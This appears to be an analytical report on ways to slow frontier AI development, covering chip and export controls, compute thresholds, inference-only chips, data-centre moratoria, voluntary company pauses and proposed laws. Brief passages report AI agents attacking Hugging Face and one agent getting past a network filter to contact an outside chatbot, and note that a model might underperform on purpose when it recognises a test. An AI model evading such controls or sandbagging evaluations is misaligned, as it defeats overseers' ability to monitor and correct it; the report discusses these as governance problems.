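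| Chip production | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Inspect output, or forbid certain designs |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others | Require chips that report their location or limit how many can work together |
| Sale and shipping | Server makers, distributors | Register each chip and check the buyer |
| Data centres | Cloud companies, AI developers | Require reports on large customers, meter power, refuse building permits |
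| Training | Frontier developers | Impose duties, taxes or limits according to the compute used |

The controls at the top of the table involve the fewest companies but are the least precise. PauseAI notes that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan, and concludes that in some ways the pause button already exists. Using those switches would also stop production of advanced chips for phones and ordinary computers, and it would not stop the AI chips already in data centres. Rules for training runs are much more precise, but to enforce them a regulator has to know what happens inside many data centres.

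*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for halting progress towards superintelligence and claims that governments could find and monitor every relevant facility with little effect on consumer hardware. This is plausible for training runs as large as Astra's. But Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised systems, such as military ones, could be dangerous with far less compute, and that governments would need other ways to control them.

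### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Exporters need a licence for chips above certain performance limits, and officials can refuse it. The main aim is to keep China behind in technology that matters for national security, not to slow AI everywhere.

American policy on chip exports to China has changed repeatedly. For some time the best chip Nvidia could sell there was the H20, a weakened version of its H200. President Trump then approved sales of the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power and nine times the maximum that American export thresholds allow. Trump declined to approve the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip for the Chinese market, which the Institute for Progress rates at more than 12 times the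 H20.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the new policy would let Chinese customers buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink America's compute advantage to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold, depending partly on Chinese demand. At 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of compute, the rate used earlier, these figures correspond to leads of less than one month and about 8.9 months. The conversion is rough because that rate comes from comparing only the leading developers.

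Smugglers also evade controls on sales. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to use mobile networks to check where chips are, reports that Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reached forbidden destinations in the three months to July 2025. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two people in California with sending chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over an alleged scheme to route more than $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork. Investigators had to reconstruct the routes months or years later from shipping and payment records.

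If a smuggled chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips, about a quarter of what OpenAI probably used to train Astra. Those chips would also be spread among many buyers. Smuggling on this scale can keep a Chinese developer competitive, but it would take a long time to give one a cluster as large as OpenAI's.

Legal loopholes may have mattered as much. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, describes how Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled components before controls on them took effect. TSMC made more than three million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, for Chinese companies' AI work, sometimes in violation of American rules.

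Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which a rule about sales doesn't prevent. The Institute for Progress has estimated that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's chip supply, and new American rules are meant to restrict it. Renting is easier to reverse than selling, because a cloud company can cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. If a government could make cloud companies check their customers and watch for large training runs, it would have more influence over a developer that rented chips than over one that owned them.

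### Whether the controls bought time or built a rival

Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek. The company reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2,788,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Some people took this as proof that advanced AI no longer requires huge numbers of American chips. Gregory Allen rejected that conclusion in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. The figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments, later stages of training and the cost of running the model for customers. Allen did see some merit in the separate claim that DeepSeek's efficiency gains showed that controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI.

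DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800 chips. According to the Institute for Progress, it could buy them legally because the American government was slow to restrict them. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of how a Chinese developer would do under effective controls.

The compute gap is better evidence that the controls delayed China's AI development. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. It is less clear how much of China's shortage the controls caused. Richer American companies would have bought more chips anyway, but the estimate of nearly a million H200s suggests that Chinese companies would have bought many more than they did if they could.

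A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which then earns money to improve its products. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks of controlling compute. Fithian says that China has probably come closest of any country to building its own complete chip supply chain, because the United States and its allies shut it out of parts of theirs.

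Blocking chip sales to China increases demand for Chinese chips, while blocking sales of lithography machines limits how many chips Chinese factories can make. According to Fithian, China can build the second-best kind of lithography machine but still needs parts from abroad. As long as production is the bottleneck, extra demand can do little to raise output. The worst combination would be to sell the machines but not the chips, because this would create a market for the rival's chip industry and equip that industry to supply it.

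China might have built its own chip industry even if the United States had sold it chips freely. Tom's Hardware's *The Senate's new SAFE bill is set to curb access* reports that China was considering its own limits on Nvidia chips, to favour domestic companies and protect itself from trade disruptions. That suggests Beijing would now support its chip makers whatever Washington did. But the controls may have persuaded Beijing in the first place that American supplies were unreliable. They probably gained time up to 2026, and their long-term effect on Chinese chip making is uncertain.

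People who want AI development to slow everywhere have a further reason to doubt a ban on chip sales to China. The Institute for Progress points out that when supply is tight, making H200s for China takes memory and factory capacity from chips for America and its allies. Banning those sales therefore leaves more chips for American frontier developers, which may bring the most dangerous models sooner. It also increases the leader's advantage, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model allows more precautions, but the ban makes the world safer only if the leader takes them.

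### Thresholds that trigger duties

A compute threshold is a rule that imposes duties on a developer once a training run uses more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risk. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate how much computation a run will use before it starts, so they know whether the rules will apply. Small companies stay exempt without having to prove that their models are harmless.

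Compute thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve. If training becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year, the estimate used earlier, then about 22 months from now a developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models, which would subject many more developers to regulation. Raising the threshold to cover only the very largest runs would exempt models that the regulator once considered dangerous.

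Developers can also improve a model's performance without a larger training run, by letting it do more computation for each answer. Running a finished model is called inference. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that if developers put most of their extra compute into inference, the consequences will depend on whether they use it to serve customers or as part of a more complex training programme. When it is used to serve customers, a model below the threshold can perform like one above it if a customer pays for enough computation. When it is used in training, a developer might have one model write thousands of solutions to hard problems, then train the next model on the best ones. A regulator would have to decide whether the compute that produced those solutions counts as training.

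*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Regulators can currently tell the two apart by their patterns of computation, but those patterns may become more alike. A threshold on training also does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governments would then have to control how people run the model.

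These weaknesses matter more when the threshold determines whether a developer may train a model at all than when passing it only means more tests and reports. In the second case, the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some extra paperwork.

### Caps and taxes on research compute

Felipe Calero's plan in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* targets the compute that companies use for research. He notes that final training runs use only about a tenth of it, although this figure comes mainly from one company in one year. Much of the rest goes into experiments that produce better algorithms, so a cap on training runs alone would not limit most of that work.

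He would therefore cap the total compute that each company could use for research and development in a year. Below the cap, he would tax compute use above a threshold high enough to spare small companies, at a rate that rises steeply with use. He would also limit individual training runs, because a company could otherwise respond to the cap by cutting experiments and doing a larger final run. Suppose that a company normally uses ten units of compute for research, including one for its final run, and a cap cuts the total to five. If it gave up most of its experiments, it could still do a run four times as large as before.

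A cap limits how much compute companies can use, but its economic cost is uncertain. With a tax, the government sets the price but can't be sure how much compute companies will use. Calero prefers caps for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as loss of control, and taxes for harms that grow gradually. Companies become willing to pay more for compute as AI improves, so a fixed tax would slow them less over time. That eases some of the pressure from an overhang, but a government would have to keep raising the rate to maintain the slowdown.

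Under his plan, a company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it could manage faster progress safely. This would give it a commercial reason to fund safety research, but also to present weak evidence as strong, so regulators would need enough expertise to tell the difference.

He tentatively suggests slowing job losses with a tax that rises with a model's capability. Open-weight models limit how high this tax could go, since businesses could avoid it by running those models themselves. He rejects a flat tax on everything AI models produce, because it would burden weak and useful systems as much as dangerous ones.

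A research cap is hard to enforce. A company might describe experiments as inference, or split into several legal entities, each with its own cap. Calero suggests comparing a company's total compute with the amount it uses to serve customers, and treating related companies as one. Even then, some cases are unclear, such as an internal AI tool that helps both researchers and the finance department. A cap on each company would also mainly slow the leaders, letting followers close the gap. Calero accepts that this would make some risks worse.

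Power meters could help detect large hidden training runs. Chips that train a model together repeatedly calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use follows a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that finds this rhythm even if the operator claims to be running only inference. It caught most disguised runs within a day. Most ways of hiding the rhythm failed, but varying the amount of real work in each cycle made detection harder. The method suits Calero's limit on single runs better than his cap on research, because hundreds of small experiments would not share one rhythm.

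The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could temporarily require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would stop all training. This is simpler to check than a partial cap, since nobody has to decide which research counts towards the cap.

*AI Breakout Time*, a forum post about enforcing a pause, argues against setting limits too high, because existing models already help researchers build the next ones and each step towards dangerous AI therefore takes less time than the last. If going from 60% to 80% of the way to dangerous AI took eight months and the remaining 20% took four, a limit at 60% would leave twelve months to catch someone breaking it, but a limit at 80% would leave only four. A lower limit gives more warning, but it also forbids more useful work and is easier to break, because more groups can reach it.

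### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years on training new frontier models. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and make inference-only chips instead. People could keep using existing AI, but developers would gradually lose the equipment to build stronger systems. Three of the researchers, all professors at Berkeley, summarised the plan for Mint.

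Training an AI model requires operations that inference, or running the trained model, does not. During inference, a chip passes data through a model whose parameters stay fixed. During training, it must also work out how each parameter contributed to the error and adjust that parameter, billions of times over. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author of the proposal, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training. Designers could also make the chip run only models that had passed safety tests.

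The most extreme version builds a single model permanently into the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes such a chip, the HC1, made by a start-up called Taalas. It can run only one model, a version of Meta's Llama with eight billion parameters. Taalas claimed that it produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but no independent tests had confirmed this. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 such chips. Companies have had little reason to buy them for frontier models because a better model usually appears within months, but a long pause would remove that drawback.

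Ordinary inference chips would not be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that people could probably adapt some of them for training without much effort. It estimates that suitable chips are one to four years away. Until then, a pause would depend on registering and inspecting existing training chips. Fithian thinks governments could find most of them through sales and tax records, because businesses that buy $10 million of equipment want to claim the tax deduction. He also says the tools for checking how operators use the chips are still in development.

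A further difficulty is that training could become much more efficient during the pause. The table shows how many of today's chips it would take to repeat Astra's training in the same time, assuming the original run used 100,000. The highest rate of improvement is the current estimate of 3.5-fold a year, and the other two are invented.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
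|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | about 13,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2-fold | about 3,100 | about 100 |
| 3.5-fold | about 190 | fewer than 1 |

If algorithmic efficiency kept improving at the current rate, nobody could enforce the pause for ten years. Progress would probably slow, since researchers would have far fewer chips to test new methods on. A developer who broke the rules would also gain little by matching a model that everyone could already use, and might need ten times as many chips to build a much better one. The three professors accept that the length of the pause depends on how fast efficiency improves. The plan is therefore much more convincing for five years than for ten, unless governments also restrict research on algorithms.

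Restricting that research would be difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, so researchers could develop better algorithms in a secret data centre and use them there.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause but do not trust each other. Each would keep to the pause only while it could verify that the other was doing so. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, which might make China interested in joining. If China refused, other countries could slow it down by withholding equipment, but Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower is much harder than agreeing on one.

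If data centres had only inference chips, there would be less capacity for a sudden jump when the pause ended than under a cap that let companies keep buying ordinary chips. But factories would then need time to switch back, and a country that had secretly kept its old chips would have an advantage. Building a model permanently into chips also preserves its flaws. If somebody found a way around the safeguards of a model built into a million chips, its developer could not retrain it, but could filter its inputs and outputs or replace the chips.

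The three professors warn that developers of approved models could become monopolists, since no competitor could train a better model. They suggest regulation to stop those companies from exploiting their position. They also propose internationally supervised centres where scientists could still use training chips for research that others could inspect.

### Limits on building data centres

Texas paused data-centre approvals in August 2026, and some local governments elsewhere have also adopted moratoria. These measures are mostly about power, water and electricity prices. People can support them without believing that AI could escape human control, which is partly why these moratoria have spread faster than rules on training.

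A local ban mainly moves AI development elsewhere. Developers have already bought or reserved their chips and can install them in another state. Suppose a state with 15% of the country's planned capacity imposes a ban, and developers build four fifths of that capacity in other states. The country then loses 3% of its planned total. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers make up that loss in about a week. Even if they could move none of the capacity, the delay would be about five weeks.

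A national moratorium on new data centres would do more than a local one, because companies could not avoid it by moving elsewhere in the country. It would slow AI substantially only if buildings and power were scarcer than chips. It could also reduce the public control it was meant to increase, if companies responded by building abroad, where American inspectors would have less authority, or by spreading their chips over many small sites, which are harder to monitor.

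Companies that could not expand would also choose what to cut, and a developer in a close race has reason to protect research and limit what it offers customers, at least until the lost revenue becomes a problem. Calero objects that a moratorium restricts ordinary use of AI as much as research. It would also affect specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would give society less chance to adapt to weaker AI before stronger AI arrives.

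In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research together. Semafor's article on the plan, *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, argues that today's models could still drive years of economic growth, as long as companies built more data centres to run them. According to Gan, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and allow training only in audited data centres. Building more data centres would also leave more unused training capacity when the pause ended, unless the new ones held chips that could not train models.

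Local moratoria may still matter politically. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described how public anger over data centres merged with fears about AI safety in the late summer of 2026. A campaign that begins over electricity bills could therefore lead to rules on training, though it might equally end once companies agree to pay for their own power.

### Surveillance and control of the switch

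Stricter limits on compute require more intrusive monitoring. A power meter reveals little about what people do with an AI model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers software that would detect forbidden research by AI systems by reading users' prompts, the models' answers and the models' use of other programs. The software would have to cover almost every relevant data centre, because running a model takes relatively few chips. A government could also use it to look for journalists' sources or political opponents.

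Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, develop monitoring methods that protect privacy, and restrict controls on compute to dangers that justify acting before any harm occurs. These limits would protect most people's computers but do less for the customers of large AI companies, whose conversations pass through the data centres that a regulator would want to watch. Monitoring could also leak a developer's methods to competitors or foreign spies, and so speed up the developers it was supposed to restrain.

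A government that could remotely switch off chips to stop a forbidden training run could also shut down a rival country's hospitals and banks, if they relied on the same chips. Hackers who broke into the system could do the same. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky training run before it starts. Requiring the same approval for a shutdown would make the off switch harder to abuse, but it would also let one party block a shutdown in an emergency.

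## Pauses and legal limits on developers

Instead of controlling chips, people can try to restrain the developers themselves. One company can stop by itself, several can stop together, or a law can bind them all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, compares these options in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

| Who stops | What it takes | Main weakness |
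|---|---|---|
| One company | Only its own decision | Rivals carry on, and the company can restart whenever it likes |
| Several companies together | Trust, a way to check on one another, and permission under competition law | Members can leave, and outsiders never joined |
| Every developer in a country, by law | A majority in the legislature and a regulator able to judge AI models | Foreign developers carry on, and a bad rule may be hard to repeal |

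A company that is ahead can use its lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until its competitors catch up. A company can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for the others to use. Neither choice gives anyone new power over the industry, but the developers that stay in the race remain as dangerous as before.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic law, because governments exist partly to solve problems that private companies can't solve by coordinating. If a company's mistake could kill everyone, he thinks the company should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and get a neutral body to approve it.

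### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing viruses might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and to keep postponing a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines on this basis in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

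Laboratories appear to have kept to the moratorium for the seven months before Asilomar. Leaders in the field had asked for it, and they would be giving up their own experiments. They specified exactly which experiments should stop and proposed a conference to decide the next steps, so nobody had to stop indefinitely. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and no biotechnology industry yet had money at stake.

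The second pause worked through public funding for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities, such as making a virus spread more easily. On 17 October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH let some projects resume after reviewing them, and lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, once the government had rules for reviewing such proposals one by one.

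This pause held for three years because the government was paying for the research, but it did not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories. It was also hard to determine which experiments the pause covered, because that depended on predicting what they might produce. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover an American grant for experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, as long as the researchers stopped if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

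AI developers face the same difficulty in a worse form, because they often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas Berg's group could describe a dangerous experiment before anyone did it. Frontier developers also raise money privately, so no public funder can stop them by withholding a grant. A company that waits may lose customers as well as time.

### What companies have stopped by themselves

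Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were not good enough. It dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change did not stop or start any training, and no rival had to respond. OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025, when it allowed itself to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

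The new condition is reasonable in that a company that pauses without a lead may let a less careful competitor get ahead. But a promise that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead gives no protection in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. At least one rival would refuse, so Anthropic would never have to slow down.

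Even without binding promises, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work later that year.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run of this kind, until 28 August | Internal work that met stricter controls | xAI released Grok 4.6; Anthropic paused some of its own riskier training for several weeks |
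| OpenAI, from late September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models; the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on less capable models | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model, until January at the earliest; general release of some frontier models | Smaller experiments, safety research and sales of existing models | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

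Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Pretraining is the earlier and usually larger stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. The first came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 20 September, another agent got past a network filter during a training run and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses show that a frontier developer can halt expensive work quickly, but not that it would do so before something went wrong. Diario TI reports that by the end of November OpenAI had rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High for its ability to improve AI, so the pause evidently did not keep the company from building stronger models for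 long.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its new model from November to January to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. It says that no incident prompted the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to security, alignment and monitoring, and that well over 100 more would follow. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

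Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. But the blog accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic had already told investors, in a filing of 26 October, that it had delayed a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in such a filing would carry legal risk. Anthropic also kept selling new products, including two models it released on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

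The delay is small compared with how much AI progress has accelerated. Diario TI reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's rate of progress nearly doubled in a year, mainly because Anthropic used its own AI. If a year's progress now takes six months, a six-week delay makes up for less than a quarter of the six months lost.

Rivals did not visibly slow down in response to Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have trained them earlier, so their release doesn't show how it reacted to the delay. Any reaction would appear in decisions about the next round of training, which companies don't usually announce.

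### Amodei's five principles

Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. In his November essay, Amodei outlines a law built on five principles. Diario TI describes them in most detail:

1. **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess a new frontier model's alignment and security when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as before release. It would have to report serious incidents.
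2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do.
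4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The fifth principle reflects Amodei's preference for limits on capability over caps on compute. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute cap allows steadily stronger models, whereas a capability threshold stays tied to what makes a model dangerous. But officials can count chips before training begins. To apply a capability threshold, they would have to forecast a model's abilities from smaller models or test unfinished versions during training. If they tested every month, the model could be over the threshold for up to a month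 before they found out. A model might also perform worse on purpose if it recognised the test.

The essay gives no values for the thresholds, and it is unclear what would count as a matching improvement in safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes plans for dealing with loss of control and automated AI research as "less developed" and needing much more work. A regulator that blocked every model until those plans were ready would impose a pause of unknown length, which Amodei opposes, but accepting whatever precautions companies already had would not slow anyone.

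### What a waiting period would do

Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days, far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Either wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the wait lasts W days and research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the researchers finish in W days what would otherwise take W/r. The time they lose is

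W × (1 − 1/r).

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait therefore slows development only slightly while AI just assists researchers, and slows it most if each model greatly accelerates work on the next. This makes it well suited to limiting recursive self-improvement. It also gives people time to study a model before it can influence its successor.

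The proposed legal wait applies only to a "much more capable" model, so a developer could avoid it by making many small upgrades. Five upgrades that each made research 15% faster would together double its speed, yet perhaps none would count as "much more capable". To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, not with the one just before it. They would also have to police the exemption for safety work, since research on making a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

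### OpenAI's proposal and competition law

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative. The limits would change over time, and developers would need suitable safeguards at each threshold. Unlike Amodei's plan, which relies on regulators, OpenAI's relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and, according to Diario TI, gives government no specific role.

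OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/2, and the one after it 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities (1/4). Developers can track perplexity throughout training, so they would notice quickly if a model approached a limit. Amodei welcomed the suggestion as a step towards a common measure.

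Perplexity is a poor guide to particular dangers, though. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity would also need tests of dangerous skills. Scores are also comparable only if every developer uses the same test text and adjusts for differences in how their models divide it into tokens.

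A joint pause by AI companies may also be illegal in the United States, where competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Pausing for safety reasons may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the defence that competition itself was too dangerous.

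This is why Amodei wants government support for some kinds of coordination. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or a regulator could impose the same limit on every developer, so the companies would not need an agreement. An exemption would need to be narrow, because companies allowed to discuss slowing down could also discuss prices or how to divide customers. Even without an exemption, companies can pause separately, share some safety information and lobby together for a law.

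### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project sets out four options for the US government and suggests introducing them roughly from easiest to hardest. The easiest is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, which the project sees as a stopgap until the government can carry out a more precise measure.

Next, the government would adopt either the minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research, or the rule that keeps a model out of AI research until nine months after training. To enforce the safety share, auditors would check that a company had published the code and results from that compute, so they would not have to decide what counts as safety research. The company would have little reason to hide valuable capabilities work there, because it would have to publish it. The nine-month wait is at least three times as long as the one Amodei proposes.

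The last option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the government might require every company to stay below a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would then have a reason to adopt a safer method even if it were ten times less efficient, as long as their rivals had to meet the same standard.

That figure, which the project gives only as an example, is less strict than it sounds. A constant risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% in a year (1 − 0.99¹² = 0.114). If three companies each used their full allowance and their risks were independent, the total for the year would be about 30%. Nobody can measure such risks precisely, and the project admits that a subjective standard would be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Its earlier options are cruder, but outsiders could more easily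 check whether officials were applying them fairly.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) recommends preparing limits on inputs (such as compute), safety tests that developers must pass, and direct limits on the speed of progress, and eventually using all three in sequence. He thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure, but that they are also easy to game. He points out that someone can support slower progress without supporting strict safety standards, because extra time helps people build defences whatever rules the companies follow.

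### What the law already requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

California's frontier model law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, protect employees who raise concerns, and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law lets officials stop a training run because a model has become too capable.

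The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company can legally go ahead with a model even after a critical audit.

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although the White House may resist. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much more than pacing. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto of any of these bills.

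### Rules written by the largest companies

Critics, including David Sacks, often complain of regulatory capture, in which rules protect large developers from smaller rivals. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) compares pacing to a moat. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in comments quoted by Freedom Bunker that even rules that apply only to frontier developers let companies with large legal teams keep out newer competitors.

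The cost of compliance alone is unlikely to do this. Suppose following the rules costs $50 million. A newcomer that bought 100,000 chips at $40,000 each would already have spent $4 billion, so compliance would add only 1.25%. Companies far below the frontier would pay nothing.

Established companies could do more damage by influencing what the rules measure. If regulators adopted a test that suited one company's methods, rivals with a safer but unfamiliar design might fail it. A threshold set just above the leaders' current models could let them keep selling those models while blocking newcomers from overtaking them. An agency with its own technical staff would make this harder, because it would not have to rely on the companies for its tests.

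The legal wait Amodei proposes is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, which is some evidence against a purely selfish motive. But a wait hurts a company less when its rivals must wait too, so the proposal is consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest. His motive matters less than whether the rules would reduce the danger.

### Weak rules that block stronger ones

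A weak federal law could backfire through pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state laws. If it replaced California's and New York's rules with milder ones, developers would have fewer duties than before. Broad pre-emption could also override state rules unrelated to frontier models, such as an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

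Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him, agrees with both points. Mowshowitz would accept federal pre-emption of state laws on matters such as content labels and deepfakes, but only very narrow pre-emption for frontier models.

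Anthropic's record on overriding state laws is mixed. According to The Decoder, the company's legislative proposal of June 2026 would let Congress override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict. In October, a draft bill from Anthropic became public. Diario TI reports that it aimed to annul state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that Anthropic's lobbying seeks minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes in essays.

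Weak rules can also displace stronger ones without legally overriding them. New York's legislature passed a bill that banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the bill closer to California's milder law, which companies could point to. New York still kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and it might have passed nothing without California's example. One case can't show which effect is usually stronger, but it suggests that a first law tends to become the starting point for the next.

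### Compliance on paper

A developer can satisfy a rule without becoming safer. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one. If he is right, even a company that supports regulation treats the document required by law as separate from its decisions.

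The paperwork backfires, rather than just wasting effort, if it reassures people who would otherwise have demanded more or takes safety researchers away from useful work. The June proposal tries to prevent some of this. Each developer would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The proposal would also impose civil penalties for false statements and protect whistleblowers.

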